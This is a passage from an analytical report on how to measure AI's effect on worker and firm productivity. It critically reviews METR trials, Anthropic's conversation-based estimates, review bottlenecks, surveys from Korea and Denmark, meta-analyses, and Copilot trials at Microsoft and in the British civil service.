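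Some of the refusals probably reflect lower pay as well as a higher opinion of AI. METR paid $50 an hour, compared with $150 in the first trial, and a developer may be willing to work without AI for $150 but not for $50. A vendor could fairly cite the experiment as evidence that the average saving is probably above 4%, but the experiment doesn't show how far above.

METR proposes six ways to continue the research, and most of them exchange one problem for another. In a fixed-task experiment, such as the GitHub Copilot trial, the researchers choose the tasks, so developers can't withhold those where AI helps most. But the result then depends on that choice. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have much less incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part if they risked losing AI completely.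 Small effects would also be harder to detect, because developers differ greatly in speed and the experiment could no longer compare each developer's work with AI to her own work without it.

People who would not work without AI for months might do so for a few days in shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. METR also plans to study records of how developers use AI, including transcripts of their sessions, and to keep testing how well AI agents complete tasks by themselves. Neither approach requires anyone to give up AI, but records of AI use don't show how long the work would have taken without it, and an agent's test score doesn't measure what a developer gains from using the agent.

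The last proposal is a questionnaire with carefully chosen questions, but its results would still depend on who replies. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff responded at a far higher rate and reported the smallest gains.

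## From a faster task to a more productive firm

Even an accurate measure of time saved, taken from a fair sample of workers, can be a poor guide to how much more their employer will produce. Those workers have other tasks that AI doesn't speed up. They also spend part of the saved time checking and correcting the AI's work, and they don't turn all of the rest into output.

### From a task to a job

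Suppose that the tasks AI speeds up fill a share *w* of a worker's hours, and that AI cuts the time for them by a share *s*. Work that used to fill *H* hours then takes

(1 − *w*)*H* + *w*(1 − *s*)*H* = (1 − *ws*)*H*

If she fills the remaining hours with more of the same work, in the same proportions, her output rises by

1 ÷ (1 − *ws*) − 1

Engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a computer program will run if they speed up one part of it.

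If a programmer spends a quarter of her week writing code and AI halves the time this takes, *ws* is 0.125 and her output can rise by 14%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, her output could rise by only 33%, because the meetings, design, testing and reviews that fill the rest of her week would take as long as before.

| Time saving on the tasks AI speeds up | Those tasks fill 25% of hours | 50% of hours | 80% of hours |
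|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 67% | 178% |
| 100% | 33% | 100% | 400% |

For this programmer, halving the time spent on tasks that take up twice as much of the day as coding would save as much time as making coding instant. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on which tasks count as coding. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and another 15% analysing and rewriting programs. If AI halved the time spent on both, output could rise by 23%.

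The share *w* has to be based on people's hours before they had AI. If the programmer's coding time halves and she completes the same mix of tasks, coding falls from 25% of her week to about 14%. A survey taken now would record that lower share, and the formula would then give a productivity gain of 8% instead of 14%.

The choice of hours matters even more in an example from METR, which shows the same difference between the old and new mix of tasks as the earlier example of the engineer. A researcher spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with an AI agent that makes her four times as fast at coding. METR puts her total speed-up at 2.5, because today's work would have taken 20 hours without the agent. But if she also coded for four hours a day before she had the agent, her old day's work now takes five hours, a speed-up of 1.6.

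The formula can understate the gain because it treats every unit of output as containing the same proportions of coding, meetings and testing. A programmer who can skip some meetings and ship more small features may gain more than 14%, though one whose extra code waits for someone else's approval may gain less.

### From a job to a firm

For a whole company, the calculation needs three more factors: the share of workers who use AI, the share of the saving left after checking and rework, and the share of that remainder that workers put to productive use. The gain in output is roughly the product of all five shares.

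| Factor | Meaning | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of staff who use AI | Login records, or a survey that includes non-users | 50% |
| Coverage | Share of users' hours, before AI, that went to tasks they now do with it | Time sheets or diaries from before the rollout | 25% |
| Time saving | Cut in the time to a first result on those tasks | A timed comparison, ideally a randomised trial | 50% |
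| Survival | Share of that saving left after checking, correction and rework | Review times, reopened tickets, reversed changes | 70% |
| Pass-through | Share of the remaining saving that becomes more or better output | Counts of finished work, with some check on quality | 50% |

In this example the product is 2.2%. The exact figure is slightly higher, at 2.3%, because the recaptured hours are themselves more productive.

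Small errors in the five factors compound, so overstating each by a fifth makes the result 2.5 times as large, 5.4% instead of 2.2%. Multiplying averages can also give a result that is too low. If the people who use AI for more of their work also save the most time on each task, the company gains more than the averages suggest, unless the average time saving is weighted by hours of AI use.

The survival share is the fraction of the time saved by AI that is left after people check and correct its work. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and AI drafts it in 12 minutes, which saves 48. The worker then spends nine minutes checking the draft, and a colleague later spends five minutes fixing a mistake she missed. That leaves 34 of the 48 minutes, a survival share of about 70%. If the mistake had taken the colleague an hour to fix, the survival share would have been negative.

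The factors a reader still needs to apply depend on how the researchers measured the time saving. A trial that times people until they finish a correct report already includes the time they spend checking, so the survival factor should cover only later rework. The 9.5% from the trial of AI scribes at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the effect of offering the tool, so it already combines adoption, time saving and checking. Multiplying it by the share of doctors who used the scribe would count adoption twice.

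### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic has extended a calculation of this kind from single tasks to the US economy. It sampled 100,000 conversations from the free and individual paid versions of its chat service, Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, context and tools would need for the work the assistant had done. Separately, it estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including typing, reading, thinking and reviewing. By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut that time by about 80%.

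The savings varied widely between tasks. Users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum-planning work that Claude estimated would otherwise take four and a half hours, a saving of 96%. For checking diagnostic images, the saving was only 20%, probably because experts already do this quickly.

Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Claude estimated how many hours a week people in each occupation spend on each task, and Anthropic weighted the occupations using official wage data. It assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. If late-2025 AI spread to all the other tasks over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, roughly doubling the growth rate since 2019. About 1.1 points of that come from efficiency alone, and the rest assumes that companies also invest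 more as their workers become more productive.

Anthropic weighted the logarithm of each task's speed-up factor by the task's share of work, which gives larger gains than the formula above when time savings are large. For the programmer who spends a quarter of her week on code, a 10% time saving gives a gain of about 2.6% by either method. An 80% saving gives 25% by the formula above and 50% by Anthropic's method, which is more than the formula gives even for instant coding. Anthropic's method assumes that extra code can partly substitute for doing more of her other work.

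The tasks Claude is regularly used for make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. Saving 80% of the time on those tasks would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years by Anthropic's method, but about 0.9 by the formula above.

### How Anthropic checked Claude's estimates

In one of two tests of the estimates, Anthropic reworded the prompt and ran each version on 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that Claude's answers are stable, but they could still be consistently too high or too low.

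The better test used 1,000 real software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. Claude saw only each task's title and a short description, while the developers who made the original forecasts knew the project. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.44 between Claude's estimates and the recorded times and 0.50 for the developers' forecasts. The developers were clearly better at predicting the size of the differences between tasks, with a correlation of 0.67 on logarithms against Claude's 0.46. Giving Claude ten worked examples slightly lowered its Spearman correlation, to 0.39.

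Claude ranked the tasks reasonably well, but its estimates could still be too high overall, because doubling every one would leave both correlations unchanged. Anthropic found that Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and overestimated more often in general. If the average task takes 45 minutes by hand instead of 90, and 18 minutes with Claude, the time saving is 60% instead of 80%. The software test also checked only the estimates of time without AI. Anthropic couldn't check the estimates of time with AI because it had no record of how long its users took.

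The estimate of time spent with AI is probably too low, because a transcript doesn't include work done after the chat ends. Anthropic's prompt told Claude to count time spent applying suggestions or running code outside the conversation, but Claude had no record of that time to base its estimate on. If a user spends 18 minutes in the chat and 20 more finishing the document elsewhere, the saving on a 90-minute task falls from 80% to 58%, and the speed-up factor falls from 5 to 2.4. Anthropic lists this as a limitation and notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and some negative results. It also acknowledges that people probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with most.

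### Why the estimate fell

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation with a million chat conversations and a million requests from its API, which companies' own software uses to send work to Claude. This time it also had Claude judge whether each task had succeeded, and the success rate was 67% in chats and 49% for API requests. Anthropic multiplied each task's time saving, in logarithms, by its success rate, and made a separate adjustment for tasks that hold up the rest of a job.

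| Assumption | Growth per year, from chats | Growth per year, from the API |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds (the original method) | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottleneck tasks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers can easily shift to the faster tasks | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The last three rows depend on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At a value of 1, Anthropic's method gives the original 1.8 points. Anthropic used 0.5 for the bottleneck rows and 1.5 for the last row. At 0.5, its formula for an occupation reduces to the 1 ÷ (1 − *ws*) above. Nobody has measured the elasticity for most jobs, so the table is better read as a range than as a series of corrections. The 1.8-point estimate assumes both perfect reliability and fairly flexible jobs.

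Anthropic's allowance for failure may be too small. Consider a 90-minute task that takes 18 minutes with Claude and succeeds 67% of the time. Anthropic's method gives an average of about 31 minutes. But a user whose attempt fails has already spent the 18 minutes, and if she then has to do the whole task by hand, the average is 48 minutes, a saving of 47% instead of 66%. Failed attempts often produce something useful, so the true average is probably between the two. Anthropic defends its method by describing a worker who knows which parts of a task Claude can do and uses it only for those.

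The 1.8 points in the first row are also weaker confirmation of the earlier result than they seem. The larger sample contained many rare tasks, and Anthropic counted only those that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cut-off it chose because it reproduced the earlier figure. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. The estimated time saving also rose, from 80% to 92%. In the January data, the average chat covered work that would have taken a person 3.1 hours alone and took 15 minutes with Claude. The two samples were only weeks or months apart, so much of the increase probably comes from how Anthropic processed the data.

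Anthropic's later reports add evidence about users but do not establish how large the gain is. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users brought Claude more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often. This could mean that gains grow with practice, or that people who got poor answers stopped using Claude.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Among these users, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. Anthropic describes the sample as unrepresentative. About 30% of the users worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of American employment, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. The report's main text contains no new growth estimate.

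Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models every job as a bundle of tasks that AI can leave alone, speed up or take over, and adds new tasks that AI creates. Readers choose how capable AI becomes by 2030, and the scenarios range from business as usual to growth faster than any in economic history. Because the results depend on the reader's assumptions, they can't confirm or refute a figure for today's gains.

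### Estimates from agents' transcripts

Coding agents leave a fuller record than chats, because they edit the files themselves and much of the work happens inside the session. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. It had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in each transcript, with instructions to count only output the user had accepted and to give no credit for failed attempts or time spent setting up agents. METR estimated how long the work took with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message.

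The speed-up factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13, which METR calls a soft upper bound on their productivity gains. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR's staff, and were mostly higher. Several staff members also judged for a few days how much faster Claude Code had made them, and all of their estimates were lower than those from the transcripts.

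Counting ten-minute periods can make the speed-up look larger or smaller than it is. Someone who spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing appears to have spent no time on it, which inflates the speed-up, but someone who types one short message and goes to lunch appears to have worked for ten minutes, which reduces it.

A larger problem is the "Cadillac tasks" described earlier. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight finished pieces of work would not have been done without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. If they had no value, a speed-up of 4 would shrink to about 2.1. Respondents to a 2025 Anthropic staff survey likewise said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, which by the formula above implies a time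 saving of about 56% on the work done with Claude, well short of 80%.

The transcripts also suggest that people gain from running several agents at once, which ordinary trials miss. The person with the highest speed-up averaged at least 2.3 concurrent agents, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials could not capture this gain because developers were asked to finish one task at a time. METR warns that running more agents may not have caused the larger speed-up, and that the extra tasks people run in parallel may be worth less.

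### Checking, review and rework

Running more agents helps only as long as someone can direct them and check their work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied this at their own company, which has gone further than most in building its work around agents. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. The company was writing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. The researchers also compared the same employees before and after they adopted new tools, and found that their output rose.

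The limit was human attention. Agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The formula for jobs applies here too. The agents' work fills only 20% of a session, so an infinitely fast agent would shorten the session by only a fifth, a speed-up factor of 1.25. A vendor that doubled the speed of its model would shorten it by only a tenth.

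Employees responded by managing the agents more. The share of sessions spent building tools to track agents and monitor their work rose from 10% to 22%. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees about half their week, so they presumably don't read it all. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of that increase came from the company's rapid growth and its hiring of more non-technical staff, but technical employees who manage nobody still spent 16% more time in meetings.

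The survival factor should include the hours spent managing agents. Rework seems to have been less of a problem at Anthropic. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the same study, reports that people deleted or reversed code by agents no more often than code by humans. The study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters' code output rose considerably. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assign agents at random, and the engineers who expected to gain most may have adopted them first. Reversals also reflect only the faults people notice, and people who cannot read all of their agents' output will notice fewer.

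The value of the extra output is harder to judge. According to the summary, commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the paper does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The rise in sales and contracts per person suggests that some of the gain was real, but a company whose product is in high demand would probably close more sales per representative anyway.

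In most companies one person produces the work and another approves it, which can stop a productivity gain from reaching customers. Suppose a software team can review 100 changes a week and its programmers submit 90. If AI helps them submit 120, the team can still release only 100, so a 33% increase in submitted changes becomes an 11% increase in released ones. The unreviewed changes pile up until reviewers become less careful or the programmers slow down.

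Delays grow well before the reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and reviews take a random length of time, a change spends on average 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) weeks between submission and approval. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week, that average is half a working day when 90 arrive each week, a full day at 95, and a whole week at 99. A team that writes 10% more code can therefore take longer to deliver each change. Real reviewers can hurry or put urgent changes first, so the delays will not follow the formula exactly.

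Hale (2026), in *'Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner'*, reports on an industry study that reached a similar conclusion. It found that companies mostly use AI to write code faster, which has not yet improved productivity across software development as a whole.

Companies can remove some of these bottlenecks by changing who does what. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and the interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. All were customers, and Anthropic benefits if disappointed buyers decide to reorganise instead of cancelling. But an approval step that held up 20% of changes before AI will hold up more afterwards, and a better model won't fix that on its own.

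Checking AI output also requires expertise. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can produce a broad overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. He added that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks. The survival share is therefore likely to be lowest for the tasks where the advertised savings are largest, unless the people checking the work know the subject well.

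### From saved time to output

Workers can use any remaining time saved for more work, better work, longer breaks or an earlier finish. Forrester's studies assume, without measuring it, that half of this time becomes productive. An employer can gain by getting more output from its staff or by producing the same amount with fewer people.

The second way works only if the savings add up to whole jobs. If each of 20 people in an accounts department saves four hours a week, the department can eventually do without two of them. If each saves half an hour, the total is ten hours, a quarter of a job, which is too little to leave a post unfilled. The company can still gain from the extra half-hours, but only if there is more accounting worth doing. The companies in Anthropic's interviews described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which suggests that at least some of them have turned saved time into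 lower staff costs.

The Korean survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* is one of the few attempts to measure pass-through. Two economists at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. The bank, rather than an AI vendor, funded the survey. In the previous week, 37.4% of the workers had used generative AI at work. Their time savings averaged 3.8%, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. On average, about 70% of a user's saving came from a single task.

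Workers in the survey reported how AI had changed their weekly hours on each of their main tasks, and separately reported their current volume of output, with output before AI set at 100. Among the 1,835 users in the main analysis, a worker who saved an extra 1% of her time reported on average 0.00% more output, after allowing for occupation, industry, age and other differences. The standard error was 0.162, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32% to +0.32%. If workers had put all their saved time into more work, the figure would have been about 1%.

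Taken at face value, this rules out full pass-through and makes anything above a third unlikely. But people remember their hours imprecisely, and random errors in the reported time savings push the estimated link with output towards zero. If half the variation in reported savings were noise, a true pass-through of 50% would appear as about 25%.

The other reason is that the survey measured the change in hours after workers had decided what to do with their gains. Suppose AI speeds up two analysts' work equally. One produces the same reports in less time, so she reports a time saving and output of 100. The other uses all of the freed time to write more reports, so he reports no time saving and output of 110. Both have gained, but the larger time saving goes with the smaller output. If the survey included people like these along with others who gained both time and output, the correlation could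 be near zero even if many workers had become more productive. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI has not raised output.

Workers' breaks give more direct evidence of where the time went. Among users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. If this covers the same people who saved 3.8% of their working time, leisure absorbed just over a third of the saving, less than the paper's summary implies by calling leisure the main use of the saved time. The rest may have gone into other tasks, better work or shorter days. The survey covered the volume of output but not its quality, so it would have missed an analyst using the time to check her figures twice.

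In the survey, 36.1% of users said AI had reduced their output, and about 40% of those blamed unfamiliarity with the tool. This suggests that inexperience partly explains the weak link between time saved and output, and the researchers expect gains to grow as workers learn. They also think many salaried workers have a fixed amount of work, so finishing early gives them free time but no extra pay. Workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs even when their output had not changed. A firm may value that satisfaction for its effect on staff turnover, but it will not show up in output per worker.

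Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported average time savings of about 3%, close to the Korean figure. Chatbots had no significant effect on recorded earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1%.

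The Danish registers are more reliable than workers' memories, but they record pay and hours, not output. A worker who produces 3% more in the same hours for the same salary has the same record as one who spends the saved time on breaks. Recorded hours may also change little for salaried staff, even if the time they actually work changes. So the study shows that workers gained almost nothing in pay or shorter recorded hours, but not whether their employers gained. It also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were far less capable than today's agents.

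## What trials and work records show

The Danish study avoided one weakness of surveys by taking pay and hours from official registers instead of workers' memories. Other researchers have used records of the work itself, and some have also run randomised trials. But a trial may still measure time saved with a questionnaire, and a company may have complete logs of its programmers' work without a fair group to compare them with.

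In trials, researchers often give participants one short task that suits the tool, and AI models may have improved a great deal by the time the results appear. Work logs record that a programmer submitted a change to the code, but not whether the change was good or whether anyone needed it. If managers set a target for the number of changes, programmers can reach it by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

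### The pooled evidence on programming

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity into one average in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026). They started from 10,115 records published up to early December 2025 and excluded studies that only asked programmers how productive they felt. Ten of the 14 studies assigned AI at random. Nine measured how long tasks took, four counted commits, and one counted lines of code.

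The researchers used Hedges' *g* to put minutes and commits on one scale. It is the difference between the average result with AI and the average without it, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results are spread), with a correction for small samples. The 14 studies gave 16 effect sizes, with a pooled *g* of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). If results follow a bell curve, a typical programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

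| Setting | Effect sizes | Pooled *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
| Companies | 4 | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 |

The results for companies and open-source projects are not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the p-value for companies implies a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, which includes a loss as well as a gain nearly as large as the laboratory average.

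Maier and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments may overstate what companies can expect, because everyday programming involves old code, coordination with colleagues and quality checks. This is plausible, but *g* also exaggerates the difference between laboratory and company results. A programmer's weekly output in a company varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI, which raises the standard deviation and so lowers *g* for the same percentage gain. Before a trial at Microsoft described below, developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. The trial's estimated increase of 27%, which most managers would welcome, is only 0.24 more pull requests a week, a *g* of about 0.16.

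Two of the researchers rated each study for risk of bias, and all seven laboratory estimates were rated high risk, so the data can't separate the effect of an artificial laboratory setting from the effect of a weaker design. Across all settings, the higher-risk studies had an average *g* of 0.50 and the lower-risk studies 0.08, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

The studies also disagree far more than chance would explain. The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, is 99%. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.47, larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings. The interval from 0.09 to 0.58 describes uncertainty about the average effect, so a single company's result could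 fall well outside it.

Two tests for publication bias gave different results. Small studies vary more by chance, but their results should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished, one side will have fewer results. Egger's test found strong evidence of this imbalance, but trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing, found none missing. Maier and colleagues suggest that the imbalance comes from real differences between studies. They could well be right, because small laboratory experiments with large effects and big field studies with small ones would produce the same imbalance even if every result had been published.

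A much larger meta-analysis covers work of all kinds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the October 2026 run included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with generative AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53). The researchers found a similar lopsided pattern and warn that trim-and-fill can't fully settle whether it matters. They also warn that *g* treats gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality as equivalent, though a buyer would value them differently.

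In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). A vendor can therefore truthfully report that its tool improves people's performance on a task that the tool would do better alone. These comparisons come from a small part of the literature, and a task that AI can do alone in an experiment may still need a person in the workplace.

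### Coding assistants at three companies

The largest randomised trials of programmers at work took place in 2022 and 2023. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed trials at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot, then mainly a code-completion tool. Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft.

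| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined figure of 26% is an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates. Microsoft's trial has almost two thirds of the weight, so the figure depends heavily on one company, which also sells the product.

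These percentages describe developers who started using Copilot because the company offered it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers in the Copilot group signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails raised that to 42.5%. To find the effect of using the tool, the researchers essentially divided the effect of the offer by the increase in use it caused. If an offer raises a group's output by 10% and leads 40% of the group to use the tool, the gain per user is 25%. A company that buys licences for everyone and leaves their use optional should expect a gain closer to the 10%.

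The trials had other difficulties. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers without Copilot were asking for it. At the electronics manufacturer, everyone had access within six weeks. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. The remaining data gave a rough estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, but it was so uncertain that a large gain was also possible. Including that experiment lowers the combined estimated gain from 26% to 21%.

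The evidence on code quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a higher share of code after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%, which could mean that developers accepted suggestions and then tested them by trial and error.

Cui and colleagues also estimated the gain without using the random assignment, by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers who had not adopted. This method gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, where the trial gave 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where the trial gave 18%. The trial estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain much of the disagreement. But the method gave a lower figure than the trial at one company and a higher figure at the other, so readers can't assume that a study without random assignment overstates the gain.

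Newer employees gained more from Copilot than experienced ones, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the same pattern among customer support agents. They used the records of a company that gave its agents an AI tool in stages, before ChatGPT existed. The tool suggested replies to customers in online chats and, according to Cui and colleagues, raised productivity by 14%. The company did not randomly choose who got the tool first, but support departments count resolved problems, which are closer to a finished product than pull requests are.

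### Microsoft's trial of Copilot in office work

For most office jobs, nobody counts the output. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial from which Microsoft drew its customer examples. This version covers 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Copilot for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded the time everyone spent on email, meetings and documents. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies.

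Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Giving workers a Copilot licence cut this by 1.3 hours, or 11%. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had received a licence cut it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. (Microsoft's graphic also shows a 31% cut, but that figure comes from a single consumer goods company.) The 1.3-hour cut is about 3% of a 40-hour week, close to the time savings that Danish and Korean workers reported in surveys.

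The 3.6 hours come to 43 minutes a day, about three times what Microsoft's early users said they saved. Part of the difference may come from how the software measures email time. It treats email as a session that continues until the worker has gone 15 minutes without opening another message, so if someone opens two messages ten minutes apart, the gap probably counts as email time too. Copilot users also began to handle their email in longer blocks, which gave them four more hours a week of uninterrupted time. That change could reduce their recorded email time even if they read no faster.

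Workers finished documents 5% to 25% faster, though Dillon and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. They found no change in the time spent in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a shorter account of the trial, suggests that better meetings may lead people to hold more of them. Time spent in Word and the number of documents written rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers did not measure productivity directly, and the records do not show what people did with the time they saved on email.

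The researchers explain these results by distinguishing habits that a worker can change alone, such as reading email, from those that require colleagues to change too. Companies could buy only 300 licences each then, and for the typical participant only about 12% of close colleagues had one. A company-wide rollout might therefore do more. But participants with more licensed colleagues showed few differences, so having a few more users on a team was evidently not enough. Use also varied widely between companies. Participants with a licence used Copilot in an average of 6% of weeks at one company and 75% at another.

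### Two British government evaluations

The British government evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot twice over the same three months at the end of 2024, and the conclusions looked contradictory. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) evaluated a pilot with 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that time savings were leading to higher productivity.

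Users in both trials were enthusiastic, and the conclusions differ mostly because the teams asked different questions. The main result in the cross-government report was the staff's own estimates of minutes saved, with no group working without Copilot to check them against. The estimated saving of 26 minutes a day is about 6% of a civil servant's day, and both conclusions could be right if staff put little of that time into extra work.

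The Department for Business and Trade also asked users about time saved, then observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than people without it, though the saving on emails was tiny. They made presentations faster, but the results were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported in diaries that Copilot saved them time on this work. METR's early-2025 trial found the same kind of error among programmers, and a survey of minutes saved cannot detect it.

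The department's conclusion about productivity is weaker than many reports suggested. Productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, so the team collected little data on it. Most licences went to volunteers, which would tend to make the results look better, and few people took part in the observed tasks. The evaluation gives good reason to doubt the 26-minute figure for some tasks, but it doesn't show that Copilot failed to raise output.

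### Work records from 2025 and 2026

Researchers studying newer tools often cannot use random assignment. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) explain that Microsoft could not repeat its trial because its engineers already depend on Copilot. Taking it away from half of them would disrupt their work and push them towards other tools. A new trial would also measure the effect of losing Copilot rather than the benefit of having it.

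One analysis of work records compared each of 16,223 engineers' output across 43 weeks of 2025. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use, and 40.5% more in weeks of heavy use. The comparison adjusts for the hours they spent in programming software and web browsers, so longer hours alone do not explain the difference.

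The 40.5% applies only to the weeks of heaviest use, which made up 22% of all weeks. Engineers did not use Copilot at all in about a third of the weeks. If every percentage were a true effect of Copilot and the weeks were otherwise alike, Copilot would have raised total output by about 23% compared with no use. That is close to the 26% from the company trials, though the trials measured something slightly different.

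Heilman and colleagues tested other explanations. Engineers' use of Copilot in Word and Outlook was barely associated with their number of pull requests, which suggests they weren't simply using more AI of every kind in productive weeks. One engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1% to 2% more output from teammates, and the link would probably have been stronger if team deadlines were raising both Copilot use and output. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so they weren't writing more code simply by reviewing less.

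Even after these checks, the kind of work people were doing may partly explain their heavy use of Copilot. The study measures use by counting the suggestions Copilot offers as people type. An engineer who spends a week writing new code will therefore get more suggestions, and probably finish more pull requests, than in a week spent tracking down a difficult fault, even if the hours are the same. The three researchers, who all worked for Microsoft, acknowledge that they can't rule out a shift towards easier work on the basis of reviews alone.

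*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* covers newer tools that carry out whole programming tasks. Microsoft gave its engineers two of them in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The paper uses a statistical model, based on the output of engineers who adopted neither, to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the new agents. Between January and late April, they merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is a gain over those tools, not over programming without AI.

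When the researchers applied the same method to a pretend rollout date three months earlier, they found no effect (−1.1%), which suggests the adopters were not already pulling ahead. The gain lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. But these engineers chose to adopt the agents in the first week, and the study counted only those who had already been merging code regularly. An average engineer whose manager tells them to use an agent may gain less.

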